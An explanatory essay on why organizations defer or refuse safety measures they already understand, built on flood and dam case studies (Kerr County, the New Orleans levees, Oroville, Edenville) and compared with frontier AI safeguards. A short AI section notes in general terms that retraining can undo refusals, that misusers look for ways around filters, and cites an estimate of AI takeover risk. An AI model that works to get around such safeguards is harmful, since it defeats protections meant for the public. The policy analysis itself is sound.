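# Why organizations underfund safety engineering they already know how to do: flood protection and frontier AI

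## What does it mean to underfund safety work that is already understood?

Organizations that manage serious hazards often postpone or leave out protective measures they know how to build. In 2017 Kerr County, Texas, applied for federal money for a $976,000 flood warning system on the Guadalupe River, with ten high-water detectors, twenty gauges and possibly sirens (The Texas Tribune, 2025). Nobody built it, and on July 4, 2025, a flood killed more than 100 people in the county. About a year later, the county had half a dozen sirens and was still working out when to sound them, according to *Kerr County has new flood sirens* (Satija and Grunau, 2026).

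### Four situations that look alike afterwards

After a disaster, investigators can usually find some measure that would have helped and was missing. Its absence can have four quite different histories:

1. Nobody knew the fix.
2. People knew the fix, and it cost more than it was worth.
3. The fix was worth its cost to the organization, which kept putting it off.
4. The fix was worth its cost to society, but not to the organization that would have had to pay.

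Underfunding a safeguard means spending less on it than the harm it would prevent justifies, counting harm to everyone and not only to the organization. This definition excludes cases where no fix existed to fund, and cases where an organization turns down a measure that costs too much, even if the disaster then happens. The remaining cases are postponing a justified safeguard and refusing to pay for one that mostly benefits other people.

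Deferring safety work and declining to protect outsiders need different remedies. An organization that defers the work is failing by its own standards, and a deadline or a person in charge may be enough to correct the problem. Declining to protect outsiders makes financial sense for the organization, so it will continue until a law, a subsidy or a lawsuit changes that.

### The test

The classic statement of the test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (Hand, 1947), a dispute over a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose from a Manhattan pier, hit a tanker's propeller and sank with its cargo of flour. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had left the evening before, so nobody noticed the leak. The judge, Hand, reasoned that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the gravity of the injury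 (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B), and that the owner is liable for not taking those precautions if B < PL. He held that in a crowded wartime harbor the barge company should have kept an attendant aboard during working hours, and so had to bear part of the loss.

If P is a yearly probability and L the damage in money, PL is the expected annual loss. Hand's inequality treats the precaution as removing the danger entirely. Most safeguards remove only some of it, and what remains is the residual risk. A more exact version is therefore that an organization underfunds a safeguard when the safeguard costs less than the fall in expected loss it would bring. With invented figures:

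- Without the safeguard: a 1% yearly chance of $500 million in damage, an expected annual loss of $5 million.
- With the safeguard: a 0.4% yearly chance of the same damage, an expected annual loss of $2 million.
- The fall is $3 million a year, so a safeguard that costs $1 million a year passes and one that costs $4 million fails.

If the organization would bear half of the $500 million, it would save $1.5 million a year, more than the $1 million cost, so leaving the safeguard for a later budget would be deferral. If it would bear only a fifth, it would save $600,000 a year. A manager who considers only the organization's finances will refuse to fund the safeguard, although the public as a whole would gain three dollars for every dollar spent.

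Public agencies use the same rule. The Washington Military Department's guidance for flood projects defines risk as expected future losses and compares it before and after a project. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Benefit-Cost Analysis* converts future benefits to their value today (present value) and treats a project as cost-effective when its benefits divided by its costs are at least 1.0.

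A benefit-cost ratio depends heavily on which benefits are counted. FEMA training material lists damage, emergency measures, temporary facilities and loss of function, but includes casualties "typically only for earthquake, tornado, and wildfire mitigation". A flood warning system saves lives but little property, so a ratio based on that list would miss most of its value.

The Kerr County system easily passes a cost-benefit test once lives are counted. It was priced at $976,000, so leaving running costs aside, saving one life over its whole working period would have made it worth building, if a life is valued at more than about $1 million. It is harder to say how many lives it would have saved in 2025. WABE's *A decade of missed opportunities* reports that the county had settled on sensors without sirens, after some residents objected to the cost and noise, and would have relied on officials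 to pass the warning on. One local council member ignored the first two alerts on his phone on the night of the flood, but a siren helped evacuate the nearby town of Comfort, which has 2,000 people.

The refusals that left the county without a warning system do not all have the same explanation. The county's commissioners discussed flood warnings about twenty times from 2016 on. Axios' *Why Kerr County lost bid for flood warning funds* (2025) found that under a 2018 version of the plan, the county would have paid about $231,000 of the $925,000 price. Even the full price was about 1.5% of the county's annual budget, so the failure to fund the system looks like deferral.

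The city of Kerrville, however, voted 4–0 against contributing $50,000, and the local river authority later turned down a $50,000 grant that came with a $950,000 interest-free loan. Many of the people at risk were campers and tourists from elsewhere, so whichever body paid, much of the benefit would have gone to outsiders. The county received $10.2 million in federal pandemic aid in 2021 and put most of it into a radio system. It is often criticized for this, but the criticism is weaker because The Texas Tribune could not establish that the commissioners knew they could have spent the money on flood warnings.

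Tight budgets make the categories even harder to tell apart. In December 2025 The Texas Tribune interviewed Evers, an official in another Texas city who had turned down state flood money because the city could not afford its share. "I don't have this unlimited pot of money," Evers said, and wondered how anyone defends such a choice once something unlikely has happened. The worry is fair, because a town with ten projects that pass the test and money for three will leave out seven however well it chooses. In that case, whoever set the budget is responsible for the underfunding. A 1% event can also follow a sound decision, so the test has to be based on what people knew, or could easily have found out, when they decided.

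### Degrees of knowing

"Known" can mean that a specialist knows, that the people who set budgets know, or that everyone has the general idea but nobody has a design with a cost estimate. Kerr County was in each of these situations at some point.

People in the county had discussed sirens since a deadly flood in 2015. In March 2016 the county's emergency coordinator, W.B. "Dub" Thomas, told the commissioners that the existing equipment only flashed lights at river crossings, and asked for a system that one office could control. A consultant and an engineering firm then helped draw up a list of parts and a price. By October 2024 those in charge knew about both the danger and the remedy. Local officials were writing to FEMA that a flood was "likely" within a year and that a warning system would cost less than $1 million, as summarized in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Before Tragedy,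 Texas Repeatedly Rejected Pleas for Flood Alarm Funding*.

The degree of understanding matters because it shows where the failure lies. If only the specialist knows about a measure, the people who set the budget never had a choice, and the fault lies in how the organization passes information upward. If the measure has no costed design, there is no cost (B) to compare with the expected loss (PL). It then makes sense to pay for the design, which usually costs little compared with the safeguard. An organization that refuses to fund the design can keep calling the measure unproven indefinitely.

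### AI developers and their safeguards

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of ability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. California law defines frontier models by compute, the computing power used to train, study or run AI models. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and a "large" frontier developer is one that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The California Department of Technology must review these definitions by January 1, 2027. A processor that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10²⁶, so developers run many thousands of processors at once. Testing for dangers uses the same machines that can train the next model or serve customers, so safety work requires compute as well as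 money.

AI developers use several layers of safeguards. Before release, they test whether a model could help someone do things like make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and they run separate programs, called classifiers, that scan questions and answers and block the most harmful ones. They monitor use after release and restrict access to the riskiest abilities. They also guard the files that hold the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because a thief who has the files can run the model without the classifiers.

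The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, acknowledges that further training can undo the refusals, sometimes with only dozens of harmful examples.

Developers already run filters and monitoring in their products, so they fully understand these measures, including what they cost. They understand other measures only in outline. Researchers have methods for deleting dangerous knowledge from a finished model, but the Forum warns that modest retraining may bring it back. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that a model will avoid a given harmful behavior, whereas mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds. A developer that lacks such an assurance is therefore not underfunding a known safeguard, though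 one that turns off a working classifier to save compute may well be.

How much a developer does for safety depends on its safety budget, meaning the money, compute and staff time it will give up and the delay it will accept. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* treats all of these as lost usefulness, so one precaution might be as large a sacrifice as slowing the whole company's work by 20%. On this view, safety improves if the budget grows or if better techniques provide more safety for the same sacrifice.

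Redwood also explains that the idea fails when a developer chooses safety measures to satisfy regulators, outside assessors or its own worried staff, because those may not be the measures that reduce risk most. A company could therefore have a large safety budget and still underfund the safeguard that would reduce risk most.

### Why floods, and where the comparison fails

Flood protection has a long public record, and some inquiries into it had access to internal documents. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the US Army Corps of Engineers, the federal agency responsible for the city's hurricane defenses, had an outside team collect memoranda and reports from the project to build them. *Decision-Making Chronology for the Lake Pontchartrain & Vicinity Hurricane Protection Project* (Woolley and Shabman, 2008) traces some fifty years of decisions. The Corps commissioned the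 study to explain its decisions, not to evaluate them, so it is better evidence of what officials knew and considered than of who was at fault.

Nothing comparable exists for AI. Developers know what safety problems arose in training and how their models did on internal tests, but Bengio and colleagues note that much of this remains undisclosed. That has begun to change. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier developers (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). California's law lets companies design their own risk management but requires them to disclose evidence that the state can check. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as a way of producing the facts that later policy will need. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given developers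 until December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

Flood protection and frontier AI differ greatly in pace and competition. GAO's *Improved Planning Needed by Corps of Engineers* (1982) reported that the New Orleans project, which had a completion date of 1978, was half finished in 1982. Its builders had decades to notice mistakes, and no competitor stood to gain if they stopped to correct one. AI models improve from month to month, and a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious company. An explanation based on slow public appropriations will not apply to such a firm, but one based on who bears the damage might.

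Competition does not always reduce spending on safety. The previous edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found no direct studies of safety investment in the AI market, so it reasoned from economic theory and other industries. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) has since presented a mathematical model in which one AI provider sells to several rival firms that bear the cost of accidents. In the model, competition generally leads the rivals to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profit. The provider may spend too little, because its safety training benefits every customer and it recovers only part of that benefit in fees. These results are theoretical and cover everyday errors such as toxic output or unqualified advice, not catastrophes.

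The most serious difference concerns P. Decades of river gauge readings let engineers estimate how often the water will reach a given height, even if the rarest floods lie beyond the record. (L is less settled than it looks, since a levee can encourage building on the land behind it, which is known as the levee effect.) Some harms from AI are documented. Ziosi and colleagues mention models that exploited unknown software flaws and got into databases without authorization. But the gravest possible harms have no track record, and the model's abilities change with each release. People who want to misuse a model also look for ways around its filters.

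Estimates of those gravest risks differ enormously. Redwood's essay predicts that AI companies will impose roughly a 10% or 20% risk per year of AI systems taking over, a level its author thinks regulators would find insane. Many people would put the figure thousands of times lower. In the example above, raising the yearly chance from 1% to 10% raises the value of the same safeguard to $30 million a year, while lowering it to 0.01% reduces the value to $30,000. The safeguard is worth its $1 million cost at the higher estimate but not at the lower one, and no existing measurement can settle which is right. A county that wants a FEMA grant must at least show its benefit-cost ratio to someone else, but Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking, before a release, an AI developer's own judgment that the remaining risk is acceptable.

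## What did the builders of New Orleans's levees know before Hurricane Katrina, and why did they not act on it?

By the early 1990s, engineers in the Corps's New Orleans office knew that the levees they were finishing would protect the city less well than Congress had intended. They had learned this gradually since 1965. They acted on the first finding, which came before construction began, but set aside or kept studying the later ones. Woolley and Shabman, the water-policy specialists who wrote the Corps's decision chronology, attribute this mainly to rising costs, long delays and the lack of any routine for checking whether the system still met its standard.

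### How Woolley and Shabman worked

John Paul Woodley, the Army's assistant secretary for civil works, and Major General Don Riley, the Corps's director of civil works, commissioned the chronology soon after the flood. Engineers were already investigating why walls had broken, and Woodley and Riley wanted to know how those particular walls had come to be built. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Hurricane Protection Decision Chronology Origin and Purpose* (2008) describes the chronology's two authors as independent and solely responsible for the text, although the Corps's Institute for Water Resources hired and supported them.

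They arranged the project's documents by date, including 35 of the yearly sheets the Corps used to justify its budget requests. This kept them from explaining a decision by later events, and made it harder to judge an engineer working in 1965 by what computers could do in 2005. They also interviewed Corps staff and local officials, but because people remembered the same events differently, they used only accounts that matched the documents and quoted nobody.

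Corps reviewers read two drafts, and Woolley and Shabman asked them to back any correction with a document. The gaps in the files are a bigger worry. Headquarters staff had thrown papers away during office moves, and headquarters apparently had no central archive for the project's letters. Missing papers matter because several of the chronology's main findings are that something didn't happen, such as a formal warning to Congress. Woolley and Shabman found copies of some headquarters letters in the field offices and searched federal archives in Maryland and Texas, so they probably did not miss a formal warning, but they could easily have missed an informal one made by phone.

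### The system and its design storm

Much of New Orleans lies below sea level, between the Mississippi River and Lake Pontchartrain, which is open to the Gulf of Mexico. A hurricane pushes a storm surge, a rise in seawater, into the lake and up the shipping canals east of the city. The project that Congress authorized in October 1965 grew to about 125 miles of levees (earth banks) and floodwalls. The original plan also included gates to keep the surge out of the lake. A federal court stopped work on the gates in 1977 because the Army Corps of Engineers had not properly studied their environmental effects, and in 1985 the Corps chose to build higher levees along the lakefront instead.

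The federal government paid 70% of the construction cost and local bodies paid 30%, an unusually large local share for the time. Local bodies also had to maintain the finished work. Within the Corps, the New Orleans District designed and built the system, a regional division reviewed its work, and headquarters or Congress had to approve large changes.

The design standard of a protective system is the severity of event that it should withstand. For New Orleans it was an imaginary hurricane, which engineers turned into wall heights in three steps:

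1. They chose the storm's wind speed and the air pressure at its center. Lower pressure means a stronger storm.
2. They moved the storm along the worst path for each stretch of wall and calculated how high the water would rise. On the New Orleans lakefront the answer was 11.2 feet.
3. They added a margin for waves, which in some places was only a foot or two.

The Weather Bureau and the Corps defined the storm as the most severe one "reasonably characteristic" of the region. They had records of 42 hurricanes in 57 years along 400 miles of coast, and their method left out the most extreme cases. The storm they defined resembled a 1915 hurricane. Planners expected a surge of that size at New Orleans about once in 200 years, or a chance of about 39% over a century.

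The planners chose this standard because Corps policy called for at least this much protection wherever a flood could kill many people. They compared benefits with costs only afterwards, as a check, and found that the main plan's benefits were 14 times its costs.

The planners also calculated the surge from the worst hurricane they thought possible, and found that the planned walls would hold that back too. They expected only a few waves to splash over, so they had no reason to ask what would happen to an earth bank if water ran over it for hours. Woolley and Shabman found no evidence that anyone had ever considered armoring the levees (protecting their back slopes against erosion), although press reports after Katrina said that cost-benefit rules had kept the Corps from doing it.

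### Betsy: a change made on paper

Hurricane Betsy struck in September 1965, seven weeks before Congress authorized the project. Its pressure and winds were close to those of the design storm, but its waves were worse than the planners had calculated. Water went over the existing levees and about 70 people died. Two days after the authorization, the District's commander asked the regional division for permission to design for the worst possible hurricane instead, arguing that this would still be well worth the money. The division answered within a week that the District could reconsider the level of protection during detailed design.

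The District got part of what it wanted. Engineers kept the design storm, recalculated its waves, and between 1966 and 1968 raised the planned heights by one to two feet throughout the system. In the Chalmette area, east of the city, this change and an extra stretch of levee added about $13 million to the original $15 million cost. Construction did not begin until 1968, so nothing had to be rebuilt. Approval was also easy. Woolley and Shabman found a formal approval only for Chalmette, and later design papers cited that approval as authority for raising the walls elsewhere.

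### Camille: a storm beyond the worst case

In August 1969 Hurricane Camille hit the coast about 100 miles from New Orleans. The next month the District's chief of hydraulics reported that its winds were faster and its pressure lower than those of the hurricane the 1962 plan had treated as the worst possible. Less than four years after the project was authorized, this finding undermined the belief that no storm could send a serious amount of water over the walls.

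In 1979 the National Weather Service, the Weather Bureau's successor, recalculated both imaginary storms from the longer record:

| | Central pressure, 1959 (inches) | Central pressure, 1979 (inches) | Wind, 1959 (mph) | Wind, 1979 (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design storm | 27.6 | 27.35 | 100 | 100 |
| Worst possible storm | 26.9 | 26.2 | 115 | 133 |

The design storm had hardly changed. The more serious change was the wider gap between it and the worst possible storm, because a hurricane between the two in severity could now overwhelm the walls. In 1962, the planned walls were high enough for both storms. By 1984, according to Woolley and Shabman, the surge from the worst storm would have been well above them.

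The court order gave the Corps a good opportunity to respond by forcing it to reopen the plan. Its 1984 report included the design storm's new pressure, but the engineers kept using the old one in their calculations. They left out the new worst case and re-examined only the lakefront. A narrow review had an administrative advantage because the Chief of Engineers could approve a limited change alone, while a broad one would have needed a new act of Congress, and Congress had passed no bill of that kind since 1976. In a 1989 design paper, the District explained that the engineers had kept the old storm so that all sections of the system would match.

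### Sinking ground and the wrong sea level

The ground under New Orleans is sinking, so walls lose height over time. Sinking also makes height measurements inaccurate, because builders measure from benchmarks, which are fixed markers with a published elevation. If a marker with a published elevation of 10 feet has since sunk by a foot, a crew that builds a wall four feet higher than the marker will record its height as 14 feet when it is actually 13.

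In the early 1980s the National Geodetic Survey, the federal agency responsible for the markers, published corrected elevations for the area. In 1985 the regional division asked the District how it would use them. The District's chief of engineering replied that half-built projects would keep the elevations in use when their construction started. For most of this system, those elevations dated from 1964. He wrote that if new sections stood higher than old ones, the old ones would become "fuseplugs", low places where the water would come in first, and that raising the old sections "would not be practicable". The division agreed, but added that the District should consider a new analysis for dense urban areas where the correction would drastically reduce protection.

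A ring of levees protects only as well as its lowest section, so the fuseplug argument has some force. But it supports raising either every section or none, and the District had no money to raise them all. Nor did it justify keeping the problem within the Corps's regional offices, and Woolley and Shabman found no document showing that headquarters knew of the policy. The policy also failed to produce consistent heights. In 1993 the Orleans Levee District, the largest local partner, pointed out that builders were using 1983 elevations on one drainage canal and 1964 elevations on another.

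The builders also made a more basic mistake that left the walls too low. Designers calculated wall heights above local sea level, but construction crews measured them from a national reference level, which the government had fixed in 1929 using 26 tide stations in the United States and Canada, none of them in Louisiana. The project's engineers assumed that the two levels were the same, but a 1993 study found that the national one was about a foot lower. The government had removed "sea level" from the reference's name in 1973 to prevent this confusion. The District knew about the difference by 1993 but kept building as before.

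By 2005 some stretches of the system were at least three feet below their design height. Woolley and Shabman could not say how much of the shortfall came from the two measurement problems and how much from structures settling and land sinking after construction.

### Ten years spent improving a model

In the early 1960s, engineers traced storm paths by hand. Around 1980, a Corps laboratory used a computer model to study how the proposed lake gates would affect the lake's north shore. The laboratory also found that the 1962 surge estimates were probably too high for the lakefront and too low for the shipping canals and the eastern edge of Chalmette. The Corps stopped using that model on the project when it abandoned the gates.

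In 1993 the District paid for a pilot study with a newer model, ADCIRC, which produced the same pattern. Using the design storm's revised pressure added one to two feet of surge on certain storm paths under one set of assumptions, and very little under another. Even one foot mattered along the shipping canals, where the design allowed only a foot above the calculated surge. The researchers recommended a full reassessment.

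In September 1994 the District asked the division for permission to reassess the hurricane protection. It wrote that protection "appears to be deficient in some reaches", and that sinking land, rising seas and outdated elevations had together reduced it by about a foot over thirty years. But its staff then decided that the storm-surge model, ADCIRC, was not ready, because it had become unstable when they tried to reproduce Hurricane Betsy. They wanted results strong enough to justify a redesign to their superiors. The District spent $1–2 million improving the model between 1995 and 2004. Independent reviewers approved it in January 2004, and the District began to apply it with limited funds, but had made little progress on the reassessment when Katrina arrived.

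The District had good reason to distrust a model that could not reproduce a known hurricane, but it was demanding the level of proof needed to redesign a levee system, and in the meantime it told nobody outside the Corps about the problem. Tight budgets do not explain the slow pace well either, because nine years of work on the model cost less than 0.3% of the project's total price. Lack of money better explains why the Corps did not raise the walls than why it did not find out how high they needed to be.

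Researchers at Louisiana State University were less cautious and used ADCIRC to show what a stronger hurricane would do to the city. In 2002 the New Orleans *Times-Picayune* ran a five-part series on the danger. The public could therefore read that an exceptional storm might flood New Orleans, but not that the walls might fail to hold back the storm they were designed for.

### A growing bill and a flat budget

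The project's estimated cost rose from $80 million in 1965 to more than $800 million in 1982. It fell to about $500 million when the Corps dropped the gates and inflation slowed, but was above $700 million from 1994 on. District figures attribute about 69% of the growth from 1962 to 1976 to inflation. GAO's *Army Corps of Engineers* (2005), Senate testimony by Congress's audit agency, puts the last estimate before Katrina at $738 million, with completion expected in 2015 instead of 1978.

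The Corps's national construction budget hardly grew in dollar terms after 1980. Flat budgets are only part of the explanation, because Louisiana's projects received as much as 17% of the national total in some years, and Congress chose to spend most of the state's money on things other than protecting New Orleans from hurricanes. Until 1994, about three-quarters of it went to navigation, mostly to the Red River Waterway. Between 1995 and 2005, Louisiana's flood and storm projects received $823 million, and Woolley and Shabman calculate that the New Orleans hurricane system got 17% of that.

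The local partners did not press for higher walls. Under the 70/30 split, they would have had to pay $30 million of every $100 million in improvements. By 1976 voters had turned down three proposals to raise taxes for the local share, though they approved one in 1974. In January 1978 the president of the Orleans Levee District wrote that it could not afford the project if delays pushed the cost above $400 million. Some partners asked the Corps to consider a lower standard, protection against a 1-in-100-year surge. In 2002, when the District proposed a study of protection against stronger hurricanes, local officials told it to finish the projects it had already started.

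Before Katrina, the Corps had too little money even to raise settled levees back to their design height. GAO told the Senate that federal appropriations had fallen from $15–20 million a year in the mid-1990s to $5–7 million. In May 2005 the Corps reported that several levees had settled and needed raising, and that it could not pay for new construction contracts. It said it could use $20 million in 2006, but the president requested about $3 million. The Corps knew the remedy and accepted the need for it, so this was a clear case of deferral.

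### Why the same change became so expensive

Adding a foot or two of height in 1966 would have required new drawings and a higher estimate, but once construction was under way it would have meant reworking finished sections. Builders raise levees on soft ground in layers, often years apart, so that each layer can settle before the next goes on. A late change would have taken years as well as money, and it might have needed approval from headquarters or Congress and new contributions from every local partner.

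Safety was also a reason to finish the levees before redesigning them, because an unfinished levee may protect nobody, while even a low one protects against most storms. District engineers estimated that the work they had completed by 1969 prevented about $100 million in damage during Hurricane Camille, roughly the estimated cost of the whole project at the time. Anyone who proposed stopping to redesign would have had to explain to people who had been waiting for protection since Hurricane Betsy why they would remain exposed for extra years.

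From the late 1970s, successive presidential administrations wanted water projects to maximize net economic benefit, and some officials doubted the practice of building to a fixed design storm. By the mid-1980s, a request for more money would probably have subjected the project to a stricter review than it had faced in 1965.

Woolley and Shabman report no calculation of whether higher walls would have been worth their cost in those later years, but the figures from Katrina allow a crude one. The flood directly caused nearly $28 billion in property damage in greater New Orleans. If a flood of that size had a 1-in-200 chance each year, the expected annual loss was $140 million, not counting deaths. An upgrade that halved the chance would have been worth $70 million a year, nearly a tenth of the whole project's estimated cost. This estimate relies on hindsight and the true probability is uncertain,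 but it is large enough to show that the District should have done the calculation.

### No routine for checking, and no place to report

The Corps had no procedure requiring the District to keep checking whether the system would meet its standard, and no fund to pay for such checks. Woolley and Shabman conclude that this left the District to decide when the evidence was good enough to ask for changes. Officials inspected the finished levees every year, but they looked for neglected maintenance, such as uncut grass, burrowing animals and erosion, which would not reveal that a well-maintained levee was two feet too low.

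The only regular report to the administration and Congress was the budget justification sheet, which the District drafted each year to support its funding request for the next. In every sheet up to 2005, the District said that the completed project would protect against the design hurricane, although it had reason to doubt this from the early 1990s at the latest. From 2003, it added a separate note that land loss and settlement "may have impacted the ability of the project to withstand the design storm".

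Woolley and Shabman say that the sheet was never meant for technical news, and that its narrow purpose may have made it misleading without anyone intending it. They are probably right about the motive, but the form of the sheet made candor difficult. An official asking for money to finish a project can hardly write that it will fall short when finished, unless the same page offers a remedy and an estimate of its cost. The District could not offer a remedy or an estimate until its model was ready.

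The completion figures on the sheets added to the false impression. From about 1994, the sheets listed Chalmette as 98% complete and the unit that covered most of New Orleans as 90% complete or slightly more. Project managers based these figures on professional judgment, without a formula, and GAO put Chalmette at 90%. More importantly, the percentages measured progress toward planned heights that dated largely from the 1960s, so a levee could count as finished while standing well below the height the city needed.

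Woolley and Shabman found no formal message before 2005 warning headquarters, Congress or the local partners about the growing risk that a surge would overtop the walls. In November 2005, ten weeks after the flood, GAO told senators about levees that had settled, but still did not mention the outdated benchmarks or the mistake about sea level.

### What earlier action could have achieved

According to Woolley and Shabman, the District's leaders knew about the shortfall only "in the most general terms". They could not have said exactly which sections were too low, or by how much. Woolley and Shabman doubt that the studies, approvals, funding and construction would have been complete by 2005 even if the leaders had raised the alarm in the early 1990s.

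Katrina was also larger than anything the builders had planned for. Around Chalmette, the water rose to between 15.5 and 18.7 feet, not counting waves, against design heights of 14.5 to 18 feet. Because much of the city lies below sea level inside a single ring of defenses, one breach could flood a large part of it. Woolley and Shabman therefore question whether a system built and maintained as intended would have prevented most of the flooding. The stronger design that the District requested in 1965 might not have been enough either, since the worst hurricane in the 1962 plan would have raised the water at Chalmette to only 13.8 feet. Height was not the problem on two drainage canals, where walls broke before the water reached their tops.

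Telling people about the problem would have cost far less than rebuilding, and it would not have required a perfect model. Woolley and Shabman suggest, though they admit this is speculation, that it might have influenced where people built, how the city planned its pumps and evacuation, and which critical facilities got their own protection. Some observers thought that readers of the 2002 newspaper series had dismissed it as scaremongering, but a statement from the Corps that its own walls were too low would have been harder to dismiss.

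## Do other dam and flood inquiries find the same causes?

In New Orleans, engineers knew in general terms that the levees were too low, but no Corps routine required them to find out by how much. Three later disasters were partly similar. The owner of Oroville Dam in California had the relevant geology reports in its files, but for decades nobody studied them properly. At Edenville Dam in Michigan, the owners and regulators knew that the spillway was too small, but the dam failed at a weak spot that none of them had recognized. Officials in Kerr County, Texas, had a plan and a price for it, but could not agree on who should pay.

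### Oroville: cracks that came to seem normal

Oroville Dam, which the California Department of Water Resources finished in 1968, is the tallest dam in the United States, at 770 feet. Surplus water normally leaves the lake through gates and runs down a concrete chute about 3,000 feet long. If the lake rises too far, water also spills over a concrete wall, the emergency spillway, and down a natural hillside. On February 7, 2017, part of the chute broke up while it was carrying water. Five days later, erosion on the hillside was moving back toward the emergency spillway, and officials ordered an evacuation.

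The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses hydroelectric dams, made the Department hire six outside specialists to explain what had happened. The Independent Forensic Team (2018) traced the break to the chute's design and construction:

1. Drainpipes under the concrete stuck up into it. The design called for a slab at least 15 inches thick and pipes four inches wide, but the builders used six-inch pipes, which left the concrete even thinner above them.
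2. The slab cracked along the pipes almost immediately after construction.
3. Water rushing down the chute got in through cracks and joints and pushed the slab up from below.
4. In 2017 it pushed hard enough to lift a section. The weathered rock underneath washed away quickly, and more of the slab went with it.

In 1969, engineers noticed the cracks and an unexpectedly heavy flow from the drains, which they at first found "mystifying". The team found no sign that anyone did much about it. Later inspectors recorded the same things with little or no concern. Crews repaired the chute in 1977, 1985, 1997, 2009 and 2013. The Department treated the last two repairs as routine maintenance and did not submit them to its regulators, which was normal practice. The 2009 repairs began to deteriorate soon after the contractor finished.

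Staff from the Department and from its state and federal regulators inspected the chute regularly, but they often viewed it only from the deck above the gates, where they could not see the steep lower part. A larger review took place every five years, but the reviewers concentrated on what had changed since the last one and sometimes copied text from it. In 2014 a panel considered essentially the failure that began three years later, but ruled it out because its members thought the rock would resist erosion, so that a broken chute could not empty the lake. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, quoted the team's leader, John France, as saying that no past evaluation "went back thoroughly in the files".

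The files contradicted the panel's view of the rock. In 1962, geologists had described deep and irregular weathering and advised protecting the rock wherever erosion would be critical. The final geology report left out their detailed drilling logs, and over the years the Department's staff came to believe the hillside was solid. When outside groups questioned the emergency spillway in the early 2000s, the Department replied in a 2005 memo that it stood on bedrock "that will not erode". The drilling logs attached to the memo showed deep weathering, and FERC apparently missed the contradiction. In a 2009 study, the Department assumed three to four feet of loose material on the hillside, although a table in the study listed weathered rock down to 36.5 feet.

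The geologists of the 1960s had known about the rock, but the people who set budgets forty years later believed the opposite. Nobody had identified a repair that would fix the problem, so nobody had estimated what one would cost. The Las Vegas Review-Journal reported that the state's early estimate for rebuilding after the failure was more than $500 million. Reading the old records thoroughly would have cost a tiny fraction of that.

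Money played a less direct part. By contract, 29 local water agencies paid the full cost of running the dam, and the Department could spend what it judged necessary. The Independent Forensic Team thought the agencies had probably pressed the Department to keep costs down, but did not investigate this in detail. The team also heard that the Department often had enough money but could not use it because auditors in the governor's office routinely refused to approve new staff positions.

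During the emergency, managers knew about the danger but gave it too little weight. After the chute broke, the Department's geologists and dam engineers reread the old records and urged managers to keep releasing water down the damaged chute so that the lake would not reach the emergency spillway. Operations staff worried that debris and high water in the river would flood the power plant. On the evening of February 10, managers cut the release from 65,000 to 55,000 cubic feet per second, although the river beside the plant was already falling. The lake then rose over the emergency spillway for the first time, and a flow of only about 3% of the spillway's design capacity was enough to erode the hillside.

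### Edenville: the known defect and the one that gave way

Edenville Dam, an earth bank about 6,000 feet long, collapsed on May 19, 2020, and the flood destroyed Sanford Dam downstream. The Associated Press reported 150 homes lost, more than $200 million in damage, and 10,000 people evacuated (Flesher, 2022). Nobody died, largely because Midland County's emergency manager distrusted the reports from the dam and began evacuating people the night before.

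Engineers had known since 1978 that the dam's spillways could not carry the probable maximum flood, the largest flood they thought could reasonably occur there. Enlarging them would have cost $5–10 million. France, Alvi and colleagues (2022) found in *Investigation of Failures of Edenville and Sanford Dams* that none of the dam's three successive owners could pay for this from electricity sales. Two counties collected property taxes on lakefront homes, and residents enjoyed the lake, but neither the counties nor the residents had to contribute to the dam's upkeep.

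FERC could punish the last owner, Boyce Hydro, only in ways that reduced its income. In September 2018 the agency revoked Edenville's license, which ended power generation there but left the dam and its lake in place. FERC had no authority to order a dam removed except in an emergency. The state of Michigan, which took over as regulator, had that power but was still evaluating the dam in 2020. A local public body had arranged to buy the dams and planned to use local money for safety work, but Edenville collapsed before the sale.

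The upgrade passes a crude version of the cost test. France and colleagues put the yearly chance of water rising above the top of the dam at more than 0.5%. If that had caused $200 million in damage, the expected annual loss was at least $1 million, so the larger spillway could have paid for itself in five to ten years. The river alone would have done some of the damage in 2020, which lowers the figure, but the estimate also leaves out any deaths. Boyce Hydro would have had to pay the whole bill while most of the benefit went to people downstream, so the upgrade was worth its cost to society but not to the company.

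However, the lake was still 1 to 1.5 feet below the crest when a section of the bank gave way in less than ten seconds. The cause was static liquefaction, in which loose, waterlogged sand suddenly loses its strength. The builders in the 1920s had not compacted the sand in layers, as they should have. Test drillings had consistently shown loose sand, yet engineers believed the bank was compacted until some of them looked at construction photographs in 2005. Engineers had calculated the stability of only two cross-sections, and neither was in the part that failed.

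A stability calculation there would have shown that the slope was too steep. The owners would probably then have flattened or buttressed it, as had been done elsewhere along the dam, and they could afford the work. Lack of money therefore doesn't explain why the bank stayed weak, though it does explain why the spillway was never enlarged.

The small spillway still contributed to the collapse. The lake was about three feet above its previous record, and the high water almost certainly helped set off the liquefaction. France and colleagues concluded that a spillway built for an extreme flood would have kept the lake lower and "almost certainly" prevented the failure in 2020. But the weak section would have remained, and a later extreme flood could have broken it.

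The argument over the largest possible flood also drew attention away from smaller ones. A rainstorm of a size expected once in 25 to 50 years fell on saturated and partly frozen ground and produced a flood expected once in 100 to 200 years. Engineers had not considered that combination. Operators could raise the spillway gates by only about seven feet because the equipment for lifting them further was unsafe. Its replacement was planned for later that year. Opening the gates fully would have lowered the lake by about a foot, which might have been enough to prevent the failure. France and colleagues recommend that owners who cannot afford the full standard enlarge their spillways in stages.

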